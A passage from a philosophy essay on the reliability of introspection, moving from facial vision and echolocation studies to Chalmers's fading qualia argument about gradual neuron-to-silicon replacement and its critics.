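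3. They stopped the walkers' ears and left their faces bare. All four walked into the screen every time, in 400 trials. (One woman had a few early successes by blowing hard and feeling her breath come back, so the experimenters made her repeat those trials with her mouth closed.)
4. They left the ears unstopped but played a steady tone through headphones. The walkers hit the screen in all 200 trials.
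5. They put each person in a soundproof room, listening through headphones to a microphone that an experimenter carried towards a wall. All four could tell when the wall was near.

These results showed that the ears were necessary and sufficient, and that the skin of the face was neither. But people might still have been feeling pressure inside their ears, so in 1947 Philip Worchel and Dallenbach tested deaf-blind people who had normal outer ears and were used to travelling alone. Nine of them walked towards the wall 300 times each, but they were only guessing where it was. An essay by Jillian Nauss, also called *Human Echolocation*, reports the Cornell group's conclusions that deaf-blind people could not learn the skill, and that the useful cue for blind people who can hear is the sound's pitch, not its loudness.

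Smallwood was therefore wrong to think that sound played no part. He had held this view despite using the ability every day, and he gave it up only gradually, as the experiments made it harder to defend.

### Do people hear silent objects?

Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000) use these findings in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?* to argue that sighted people are also badly wrong about part of their experience.

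1. Ordinary people echolocate, which means that they use reflected sound to detect silent objects.
2. There is something it is like to do this. A wall can sound near, for instance, or a bowl hollow.
3. People often deny having any such experience.

If all three claims are true, many people are wrong about something that is present in their experience most of the time.

The evidence that people can echolocate is good. *Human Echolocation*, a chapter by Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon in Schwitzgebel's 2011 book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, describes experiments in which blindfolded sighted people learned to judge roughly how far away a wall was. Others did better than chance at telling a circle from a triangle or a square held 25 centimetres from the face. The evidence that people echolocate in daily life is more anecdotal. One company makes a practice room for musicians that can imitate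 the acoustics of a concert hall, and people who walk in typically glance up to see whether the ceiling is unusually high.

To support the claim about experience, Schwitzgebel and Gordon ask readers to close their eyes, repeat a syllable, and move a hand towards and away from their mouth. Most people can hear the sound change and are surprised by it. Schwitzgebel and Gordon themselves felt they were recognising something that had been there all along.

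People might already know about these experiences without calling them echolocation, just as someone who has never heard the word "timbre" still knows that a flute sounds different from a trumpet. Schwitzgebel and Gordon reply that nobody is surprised to hear the difference between a flute and a trumpet, whereas people are surprised to find that they can hear a hand in front of their mouth. But most of them had probably never considered how it would sound before they tried it. In that case, they were ignorant of the experience, but not mistaken about it as Joe is.

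One could also object that people hear only their own voice changing and infer that a hand is there. If someone threw a blanket over a colleague's head, you would hear a muffled voice, but you would hardly say you heard the blanket. Schwitzgebel and Gordon reply that there is no sharp line between things that make sounds and things that alter them. For example, a steel bookcase rings for about half a second after someone claps near it. The dispute seems to be partly about how to describe the experience, since everyone agrees that the voice sounds different.

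Schwitzgebel ends the chapter unsure about his own experience. He once correctly identified nine out of ten shapes in a laboratory test of echolocation. Yet when he leaned towards his computer screen saying "da da da da", he could not tell whether he had any auditory experience of its squareness.

### Feeling pressure and explaining it

Sean Allen-Hermanson argues in *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* that echolocators who deny experiencing echoes are right, because much echolocation is unconscious. The brain suppresses echoes that closely follow the original sound, so people hear one sound instead of two. Echolocators also respond to delays at least fifty times shorter than any they can consciously notice. Allen-Hermanson defends the introspection of patients who deny their blindness as well.

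Schwitzgebel and Gordon point out that people who deny hearing echoes sometimes change their minds and admit they were wrong. If both the denial and the later report were correct, these people's experience would have to go from having no echoes to being full of them within minutes, without their noticing. Allen-Hermanson replies that faint echoes may lie near the threshold of consciousness, above it for some people and below it for others. If attention can push an echo over that threshold, the change would be fairly small, and healthy people miss much bigger ones. This is a good reply for sighted people, but it does not show that any particular person who denied hearing echoes was right.

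Allen-Hermanson suggests that blind people who reported pressure on their faces really felt something there, and were wrong only in thinking that it told them where the obstacles were. They may have felt moving air, especially outdoors, where wind can help people find obstacles. He also considers whether people tense their faces when they sense that they are about to hit something. To support the claim that the sensation was real, he asks why people who were merely mistaken would so consistently report pressure on the face and not some other sensation.

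The Cornell records are evidence against moving air as the source of the pressure Smallwood felt. When he walked in socks on the double carpet, he said that the pressure felt much weaker than before, although the carpet had changed only the sound of his steps. Under the veil, which kept moving air from his face, he complained about the lack of sound but not about missing pressure. With his face bare and his ears stopped, he reported, "I am not getting any sensations at all." He may have meant only that he had no useful sensations, but his remarks suggest that the pressure came and went with the sound.

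Facial tension would explain this better, because someone who hears no obstacle has nothing to tense against. Allen-Hermanson is wary of the idea because he thinks Smallwood stopped believing in facial vision only under the veil, when he was likely to be more worried about a collision. But Smallwood had begun to have doubts during the carpet trials. Allen-Hermanson also mentions a 1964 study by Kohler in which echolocators felt pressure even with their faces anaesthetised. That is difficult to explain by moving air, and perhaps by tension too, unless the muscles kept some feeling.

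Two other people in the Cornell experiments retracted their reports of pressure. One of the sighted students decided that the pressures he thought he had felt were "matters of imagination", and Supa called those he had once reported "pure fancy". These retractions are the best evidence for Schwitzgebel and Gordon's view, because both men seem to say they had misjudged their experience. But they could have meant only that nothing had pressed on their faces. The Cornell researchers wrote that they had not designed their procedures to study introspection and had not collected such reports systematically. They were studying how people found the screen, so the reports are ambiguous, much as stroke patients' answers to "Did you feel it?" are.

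By 2011 Schwitzgebel and Gordon were less sure that reports of pressure were mistaken, partly because Gordon thought he sometimes felt it himself. They still believed that pressure usually accompanies an experience of sound rather than replacing it, so anyone who denied the sound was wrong. They also cited a 1986 study by Ono and colleagues as evidence that people go on reporting pressure after learning how the ability works. Allen-Hermanson objects that the study's experiments used light shining through closed eyelids, not echoes. Only one of the eight totally blind people interviewed for the study claimed to have facial vision.

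Facial vision is therefore strong evidence that people can be wrong about how they know something, but much weaker evidence that they can be wrong about what they feel. The difference fits a remark by Schwitzgebel (2007), in *Echolocation and Knowledge*, that people know the outward world best and know their sensory experience of it only partially and after reflection. Smallwood, for example, knew there was a wall ahead long before he realized that he was detecting it by hearing.

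### Three views of introspection

Philosophers draw different conclusions from cases like these because they start from different views of how far people can trust introspection.

*Infallibilists* hold that people cannot be wrong about how things currently seem to them. The most popular modern argument is that some judgments contain the experience they are about. When someone attends to a toothache and thinks "it feels like this", the ache supplies the meaning of "this". The person could not have had that thought without the ache, so the thought cannot be false.

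This may be right, but it guarantees very little. "It feels like this" does not classify the ache as throbbing or dull, or as worse than yesterday's. Joe could look at a shirt and correctly think "it looks like this", then wrongly add that it looks bright red. An infallibilist could say that the judgment "it looks bright red" must also contain an experience of bright red, but Joe could still make what Macpherson calls a pseudo-judgment.

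*Reliabilists* think that introspection can go wrong but rarely does in good conditions. People may make mistakes when they are distracted, upset, deluded or hurried, or when the matter is trivial or calls for a fine distinction. Allen-Hermanson's main argument for trusting people's reports of their experience is that nobody would know that other people were conscious if those reports were not fairly reliable. He notes that doctors once mistook curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, for an anaesthetic. Patients protested that they had been awake and in agony during surgery, and the doctors did not believe them.

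The curare case is a good reason to take people seriously when they say they had an experience. A doctor who treated Joe the same way would believe his complaint of a throbbing headache and conclude, as Chalmers does, that his experience had not faded. But the fact that the curare patients were right about something as obvious as agony does not show that people are right about subtler matters.

Chalmers's noticing premise is a reliabilist claim. As with his reply about blindness denial, a reliabilist must be able to say which conditions make a person's judgment unreliable before finding out whether the person was wrong.

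Sceptics think that people are often wrong about their own experience even in good conditions. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel calls the introspection of current experience "faulty, untrustworthy and misleading". One of his examples is that many people think nearly the whole scene in front of them looks sharp, although the eye resolves fine detail only in a small area at the centre. Anyone can test this by looking straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can tell which card it is.

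Allen-Hermanson answers that people who call the scene sharp may be correctly describing what they see in several quick glances. Some of them may still be mistaken, but the test gives some support to the view that introspection is reliable, because people who keep their eyes still and attend to the card soon realise that it looks indistinct.

Schwitzgebel argues more generally that careful introspectors contradict each other. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) lists disputes in the psychology of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Some researchers reported that the visual world looks flat, as if projected on a surface, while others said it looks richly three-dimensional. Some said that nearly every object looks double except the one a person is focusing on. Schwitzgebel finds this very hard to believe of his own experience, but most of his graduate students came to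 agree with it after reading the old papers.

These claims can't all be true of everyone, and it seems likely that some of the introspectors were wrong about themselves. Each claim could be true of the person who made it if people's inner lives differ enough, as the psychologist Russell Hurlburt believes. But the differences would have to be enormous and leave almost no trace in how people get around a room.

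### Shoes on feet

Researchers still disagree about whether people experience things they are not attending to. Most people who are asked whether they can feel their shoes will say yes, but it is less clear whether they were feeling them a minute earlier. On the rich view, people constantly experience many things they are not attending to, such as their shoes, the hum of traffic and mild hunger. On the thin view, they experience only the one or few things they are attending to at the time.

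In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel suggests that someone who holds the rich view may be making the mistake of a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Asking yourself whether you feel your feet may create the experience you were looking for. Trying to attend to everything at once does not avoid the problem, because spreading your attention like that is unusual too.

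However, someone who holds the thin view may be failing to notice or remember faint experiences. If you can't remember how your shoes felt two minutes ago, that hardly shows you felt nothing then. Each side can therefore explain the other's reports.

According to global workspace theory, information is conscious when it enters a workspace that makes it widely available in the brain for uses such as speech, memory and planning. This workspace is supposed to hold only a few things at a time, so the theory favours the thin view of experience. But if the rich view is true, the theory is false, so scientists would need to know how much people experience before they could rely on the theory to tell them.

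Schwitzgebel uses "luminosity" for the idea that anyone who has an experience knows about it, or is at least in a position to know. The revised version of *AI and Consciousness* (2026) includes it among the features that consciousness might have but that nobody has shown it must have. The experiences people know about are a biased sample for testing this idea. In the 2025 draft, Schwitzgebel compares inferring luminosity from them to visiting a Masonic lodge and concluding that everyone is a Freemason. Chalmers's premise has a similar difficulty, because nobody could identify a person who misjudged their experience without any outward sign.

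### Small errors and Joe's

If the thin view is right, people who hold the rich view are badly mistaken. They believe they experience their shoes, the traffic and the colour of the curtains all day, when for most of the day they experience none of these. This is the error in this section most like Joe's, because they credit themselves with far more experience than they have.

People who think they constantly feel their shoes are wrong only about the times when they are not checking. When they attend to their feet, they do feel their shoes, so their judgment at that moment is true. Joe, however, is wrong while he is checking. He attends to his experience, which is faint, and sincerely reports that it is at full strength.

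The dispute over whether the world looks flat is harder to explain away, because both sides can attend to this large feature of experience for as long as they like. Still, they might have the same experience and disagree about how to describe it. A plate seen at an angle looks oval in one sense and round in another, and someone with a theory about vision may insist on one of these descriptions. Joe's error can't be explained this way, because his judgment that the two shirts look different is wrong whatever he means by "red".

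People's many small errors about their experience do not show that they could be wrong about everything. An oven thermometer that is often a few degrees out is unlikely to show 200 degrees in a cold oven. The clearest mistakes in this section concern things that are faint, complicated or outside a person's attention, where a reliabilist would expect them. Joe, by contrast, is wrong all at once about the colour of a shirt he is staring at, the noise of a crowd and the pain in his own head. Schwitzgebel himself makes an exception for judgments like the one about the shirt, and his doubts about replaced brains do not depend on errors like Smallwood's.

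Smallwood attended to the feeling on his forehead without realizing that he was using his ears. He found out by failing at things, as many people with hemianopia do, but Joe never fails. Smallwood was also wrong about the cause of an ability, which people normally have to discover by testing, but nobody should need a test to find out whether a shirt looks vivid to them.

Healthy people resemble Joe in three of the four respects: they are sincere, they reason well, and their abilities are intact. Smallwood even changed his mind when the evidence went against him. But it is very hard to show that healthy people lack an experience they say they have. Because H.S. was blind, researchers had reason to think she might have no visual experience. They had no comparable reason to think that Smallwood felt nothing on his forehead, and they had almost nothing to go on except his word.

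## Is the replaced person like any of these people?

Chalmers stipulates that Joe's experience has faded, so no one has to prove it. Smallwood could insist that he really had felt something on his forehead, and no one could show otherwise, but the story rules out the same defence for Joe. Joe is also sincere, and he can tell apart every shade that the original man could. The remaining question is whether his mind is otherwise in order. Chalmers says it is, and uses this to distinguish Joe from people who deny their blindness, but Ned Block disagrees.

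### Two meanings of "pathology"

Block accepts much of the argument. He agrees that replacing one neuron would not make experience vanish, because the brain does everything with groups of neurons. He knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which losing a single neuron has massive effects. So if Robot has no experience, he expects someone like Joe somewhere along the row.

Block finds Joe believable because he thinks experience depends on the biology of the brain, perhaps on the way neurons combine electrical signals with chemical ones. For example, two neurons in the worm *C. elegans* fire when something touches it harshly, and the worm escapes. The same neurons also help the worm sense the position of its body by releasing a chemical without firing. A chip might copy the effects of both processes, but Block warns that it might still lack experience, just as a simulated rainstorm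 is not wet.

His case against the noticing premise goes like this.

1. Chalmers says it is implausible that a rational being "suffering from no functional pathology" could be so out of touch with its experience.
2. One thing experiences normally do is lead people to judge them correctly. Someone who attends to an experience of pink normally judges that they are seeing pink. Joe's pink experiences lead him to judge that he is seeing bright red, so his introspection has failed, and that is a pathology.
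3. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by counting the pattern of causes and effects in his brain and ignoring what his states feel like. Joe's pattern is the same as the original man's.
4. The obvious reason to count only the pattern is functionalism, the view that the pattern settles what a person experiences. But Chalmers is arguing for a view of that kind, so he cannot assume it here.

Chalmers could drop the word "pathology" and list the conditions that spoil introspection, such as distraction and self-deception, none of which Joe has. Block asks why Joe's own condition is not on the list, since it spoils introspection as thoroughly as anything could. A list based on everyday life would also leave out the denial of paralysis, which few people would have predicted before doctors saw it in stroke patients. Block thinks we have to study the mechanisms that lead from experience to judgment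 to know when introspection fails. Those mechanisms might break down while the ones for reasoning and deciding keep working.

Block uses a theory he doesn't take seriously to show how little the familiar cases prove. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose hold that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. Every accurate report people have given of their experience came from a brain full of microtubules, but Robot would have none and Joe too few. Someone who believes the theory can therefore accept all of Chalmers's evidence about ordinary people and still expect Joe to be wrong about his own experience. So can anyone who ties experience to something that neurons have and chips lack.

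Everyone who has judged their experience correctly had a brain that was both normally organised and made of neurons, so these cases cannot show which of these features kept their judgments accurate.

However, the same reply would protect some strange theories. Suppose someone claims that people's experience fades by half on their fortieth birthday, although they go on believing that nothing has changed. A survey of forty-year-olds could not refute this. Most people would dismiss it because they assume they would notice, but Block needs a different reason. He can say that nothing connects birthdays with experience, whereas swapping neurons for chips removes the only material known to have produced experience.

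Block concedes that familiar cases offer no precedent for unreliability on Joe's scale. He compares Joe's reports to a text message reading "Just ran out of milk", which would be misleading evidence of past milk if the world had come into existence a fraction of a second ago. He calls that idea absurd but not impossible. The comparison does little to weaken Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers claims only that Joe's case is very unlikely, and most people think it very unlikely that the world is a second old.

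Mogensen calls Block's complaint understandable and agrees that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. But he thinks something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case, and he would not be surprised if someone managed to repair the argument.

### Errors with a cause and errors without one

The cases in earlier sections suggest one repair. All of those people went wrong because of how their brains or eyes were working. H.S. had lost almost all of her primary visual cortex, people with hemianopia receive no usable signals from half of the scene, and people in Cohen's headset were not attending to the grey edges. Their mistakes also left traces an observer could find, such as a bruised shoulder or a wrong answer about a pair of scissors. Joe's mistake would have no cause of this kind and would leave no trace.

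Chalmers could therefore say that people are not massively wrong about their experience unless the way their brains handle information has changed. This is a generalisation from cases, so he isn't defining "unimpaired" to suit his conclusion. He also doesn't have to call the patients irrational, which was the weakest part of his reply about blindness denial. A sensible woman who had lost half her visual experience without knowing it would fit the generalisation.

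The evidence for this generalisation is one-sided, though, because clinicians see only detectable errors. A critic can also accept the generalisation but argue that brain damage causes errors about experience by breaking the link between the experience and the judgment. If experience depends on neurons, replacing them with chips breaks that link too, while leaving the judgment in place.

Chalmers also sees no principled reason why a switch to silicon should affect experience if the constant turnover of molecules in everyone's neurons does not. But someone who shares Block's view has a reason to treat the two cases differently, because the new molecules do the same electrochemical work as the old ones. That person can be confident that their own experience is not fading, but the confidence comes from a theory about the brain, not from introspection.

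The philosopher Michael Tye defends a version of the argument that Block thinks is weaker. Tye believes that silicon replacement would preserve experience because it preserves a person's evolutionary history. When he discusses whether a fully rational being could be so wrong about its own experience, he appeals to what is plausible and says little about known cases. Block counted ten uses of "plausible" and related words. Another philosopher, Adam Pautz, has pointed out an awkwardness in arguing this way. Chalmers grants that experience could fade unnoticed in some possible world, so if it cannot happen in ours, that is a contingent fact, and people cannot usually establish contingent facts by reflection alone. Chalmers largely escapes this problem because he appeals to the experience of actual people.

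Tye also says that people use the word "pain" for a state whose essence is how it feels. If replacement removed the feeling, the same word would come to refer to a state that feels like nothing, and so would express a new concept that nobody had introduced in any of the usual ways. Tye finds it more reasonable to say that the concept stays the same, and that neither the person's beliefs nor their feelings change.

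Block replies that a concept of an experience may include something like a sample of the experience. Joe's concept of pain would then contain a fainter sample than the original man's, and Robot's would contain a sample of nothing. This would be an unusual way to acquire a concept, but Block doesn't see that as a problem because replacing someone's brain with chips is also unusual.

### Believing Joe but not Robot

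In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel sets aside his doubts about ordinary introspection and argues that the fading qualia argument is meant for people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. Robot says, in the same words as Chalmers, that it has vivid experiences of red. Anyone who believed this would not need the argument, so its intended audience must start out doubting what Robot says about its experience.

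The being next to Robot in the row has one real neuron left, and it would be odd to believe that being while doubting Robot. Further along is a being Schwitzgebel calls J, which must lack experience if Robot does. Not far beyond J is another, called I, which might have a little experience. People who doubt Robot should doubt J for the same reasons. But being I is very much like J, so it is unclear why they should trust what that being says. They could start from the human end of the row and extend their trust towards Robot, or start from Robot and extend their doubt towards the human. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to prefer either direction, or to stop at any particular point.

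Chalmers has a reason for treating I and J differently. His premise is about conscious beings, and he remarks that when everything is dark inside, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong. On this view, Robot and J are not mistaken about their experience, but I, having some experience, would be. However, the same process produces the reports in all of them. Anyone who grants that J can talk about vivid reds without any experience also grants that the process can run without experience to guide it. The faint experience in I gives them little reason to expect the process to become accurate.

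Insisting that introspection can never be wrong would not help either. Doubters could then say that the beings in the middle of the row are not introspecting, and are doing whatever Robot does when it produces the same words. Macpherson's pseudo-judgments would fit this description.

Schwitzgebel also repeats his earlier point that we should expect Joe's introspection to err, because the chips send it the same signals the neurons did. He compares this to someone with excellent eyesight calling a red tree green because they are looking at it through a device that turns its light green.

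He admits that his model of introspection, in which one module collects signals from the rest of the brain, is very simplified. Perhaps people instead experience whatever the introspecting part of the brain represents. The surgeon would then have to replace that part to change the experience, and the person would have no concept or memory with which to notice the change. Schwitzgebel likens this to seeing a slightly different shade of maroon after a blink and not noticing, though he accepts that a switch from red to green would be a far larger change.

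Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if Chalmers, Robot and everyone in between were all conscious and all correct. But people who need the argument are unsure whether nature is elegant in this way. He is not arguing that silicon beings lack experience, and *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) defends the opposite view on grounds that he and Jeremy Pober call Copernican. Their reasoning, which does not depend on anyone's introspection, is that if thousands of species on different planets build cities and hold conversations, it would be suspicious if humans happened to be among the few with the right material for consciousness.

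Schwitzgebel adapted his objection from one that he and David Billy Udell published in 2021 against a test for machine consciousness. Susan Schneider had proposed finding out whether chips can support experience by gradually putting them into a person's brain and checking whether the person loses any. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that chips that copy the neurons' inputs and outputs perfectly will also copy the signals that lead the person to believe nothing is missing. This would happen even if the designers didn't intend to deceive anyone. People who doubt that silicon can support experience would therefore have no reason to accept the result.

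The test would be hard to interpret even if the chips were imperfect. Suppose a man receives a chip in his visual cortex and says that the left side of the room has gone dark. The cause might be the chip's material, or the chip might be passing on too little information, in which case a faulty implant made of neurons would have had the same effect.

### Ways for Joe to avoid the mistake

Searle's trapped patient, who knows that he is going blind but hears his own voice deny it, would not be mistaken about his experience. But his horror would have to arise while his brain kept working the same way and only its material changed.

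Chalmers thinks a change in material is unlikely to have so large an effect. He says swapping neurons for silicon might conceivably turn a few reds into blues, but could hardly turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" He thinks no sensible rule would connect an arrangement of neurons with enjoying the colours and the same arrangement in silicon with despair. Searle also considered whether the chips might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers replies that such a patient would no longer be a functional isomorph, so the case has no bearing on his claim.

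Mogensen offers a more promising solution, in which nobody along the row is both conscious and badly wrong. It depends on borderline consciousness, in which there is no definite fact about whether someone is having an experience, just as there may be no definite fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Joe would progress as follows.

1. At first the man definitely has a vivid experience of the basketball game.
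2. After many replacements, it becomes indefinite whether he has that same vivid experience or none. At no point does he have a dimmer one.
3. After more replacements, he definitely has no experience.

This would make sense if an experience were a pattern of activity across the whole brain. The chips keep the pattern going, so it never turns into the pattern of a paler experience, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares it to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which the bronze is gradually replaced with gold. At some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is bronze, but it always depicts Aristotle.

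If Joe is a borderline case of consciousness, he may still insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen does not find this troubling, because Robot would insist that it was too. Joe's insistence is also consistent with the evidence about ordinary people, since nobody has an uncontroversial example of borderline consciousness to learn from.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find borderline experience hard to accept and think there must always be a fact about whether someone has any experience. Mogensen answers that consciousness evolved gradually from single cells, and that it seems incredible that one particular generation was the first to have it. He adds that what counts as brain activity is vague, so people who identify experience with brain activity should expect borderline cases of experience. People who hold a biological theory can therefore take his route without accepting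 much that they don't already believe. Others may find borderline experience as hard to accept as Joe's mistake.

Mogensen thinks that even if there is a hidden sharp boundary, an abrupt end to vivid experience need not be mysterious. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, in fainter and fainter pencil. The socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no sentence left to read. Similarly, a person's experience might stay vivid while whatever carries it in the brain grows weaker.

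Sebastián and Martínez, whose 2024 paper Mogensen discusses, use a mathematical model to show how experience could end suddenly. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵. L corresponds to the number of working neurons, but on the equation's own scale, so an L of 0 does not mean that no neurons are working. H settles where the right-hand side is zero. When L is 0, H can settle at 1, and as L falls to −0.25, that level sinks to about 0.71. Below −0.25, H can settle only at 0, so the loss of one more neuron can end the experience.

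Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 on its way down. A man whose last crucial neuron had just been replaced would therefore have faint experiences, however briefly, and would go on calling them vivid.

### Replacing vision first

Mogensen's statue comparison works best if the chips go in at random. Suppose instead that the surgeons start by replacing all the neurons that process vision and no others. We would expect Joe to have lost his visual experience while still hearing the crowd and feeling his headache. He would then definitely be conscious, and he would definitely be wrong when he said that he could see the players.

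This imagined patient is much like someone with Anton's syndrome, so Mogensen asks Chalmers why Joe's unnoticed blindness is harder to believe in than a real patient's. Chalmers can answer that H.S. had a severe loss of function and could not say what the doctor was holding, whereas Joe has lost no function and can describe every player on the court. Joe's error is therefore less like anything doctors have seen, but it is also easier to explain, since his brain gives him no clue to it.

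Mogensen avoids the problem himself by adopting holism, the view that each part of a person's experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. On this view, replacing Joe's visual neurons cannot remove the sight of the game and leave the noise. Joe sees and hears as before if the overall pattern still counts as brain activity and experiences nothing if it doesn't, though there may be an indefinite stage in between. People who go blind after a stroke differ from Joe because their overall pattern no longer contains visual information, whereas the chips supply all of that information to Joe's.

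Chalmers accepts holism, with some reservations, so he can't easily object to this step. Someone might reject holism because they favour a theory like Victor Lamme's, on which loops of activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by themselves. But Mogensen points out that introspective processes might not have access to those loops. If Lamme is right, even a person with a healthy brain might make judgments about their experience that don't match it, and the noticing premise would be in doubt for a different reason.

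Other theories also loosen the connection between experience and introspection. According to Schwitzgebel, integrated information theory suggests that much experience arises from simple integration of information that nobody can introspect. In *Hidden Qualia*, Derek Shiller argues, without relying on any one theory, that people should not rule out experiences that introspection can never detect. His example is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. It contains most of the brain's neurons and processes sensory information, but it has few connections with the areas that probably do the introspecting. If it produced experiences, people could not detect them by introspection.

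These would be experiences that people have without knowing it, whereas Joe believes he has experiences that he lacks. Still, one of Shiller's arguments applies to both. Introspection, like eyesight, probably evolved to be as good as our ancestors needed it to be. They had no need to detect changes in experience that made no difference to how their brains worked. If introspection became accurate in this way, it need not stay accurate when the brain's material is replaced, because our ancestors never faced such a change.

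### An example with invented numbers

The argument about Joe can limit how confident someone should be that a silicon isomorph would lack experience, but only if such isomorphs are possible and surgeons could create one by gradual replacement. Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith all doubt that silicon could duplicate a brain so exactly. Schwitzgebel gives the example of nitric oxide, which spreads through brain tissue and which chips probably could not imitate without the same chemistry. Chalmers would reply that his claim is only about isomorphs, whatever they are made of.

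If Robot has no experience, then one of three things happens along the row. Experience stops suddenly, or somebody is massively wrong about it without noticing, or there is a stretch of borderline consciousness. (Searle's trapped patient would be another possibility, but this example follows Chalmers and gives him no weight.) A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. A consistent person's credences must satisfy

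P(Robot lacks experience) ≤ P(sudden loss) + P(massive unnoticed error) + P(borderline consciousness).

The figures in this table are invented to show how the limit moves.

| Invented credence in | Before reading about the cases | If the cases count heavily | If the cases count lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Massive unnoticed error | 5% | 30% | 8% |
| Borderline consciousness | 1% | 1% | 1% |
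| Highest consistent credence that Robot lacks experience | 7% | 32% | 10% |

The bottom row gives ceilings, and a person may well have a lower credence for other reasons. A reader struck by H.S. and the man who saw only grey might raise their credence in massive unnoticed error from 5 to 30 per cent, which would raise the ceiling from 7 to 32. But the error that matters is Joe's, which happens with every function intact, and none of the patients made an error like that. Someone who thinks errors about experience always have a functional cause might go only from 5 to 8, for a ceiling of 10. Mogensen's readers could raise the ceiling to 26 by giving borderline consciousness 20 per cent and leaving the other figures in the first column unchanged.

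The same sum could also support a higher credence in massive unnoticed error. A woman might start with a credence of 50 per cent that Robot lacks experience, because she has no idea whether silicon can support any, and also hold the three credences in the first column, which add up to 7 per cent. Her credences are inconsistent, and Chalmers would have her cut the 50 to 7. But she could just as consistently keep the 50 and raise her credence in massive unnoticed error from 5 to 48.

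What she should do depends on which figure she had better grounds for. If she chose 5 per cent because she felt that people know their own experience, the patients give her some reason to distrust that feeling. If she chose 50 per cent only to admit ignorance, she has little reason to defend that figure either. She might settle on 20 per cent for Robot and 18 per cent for the error.
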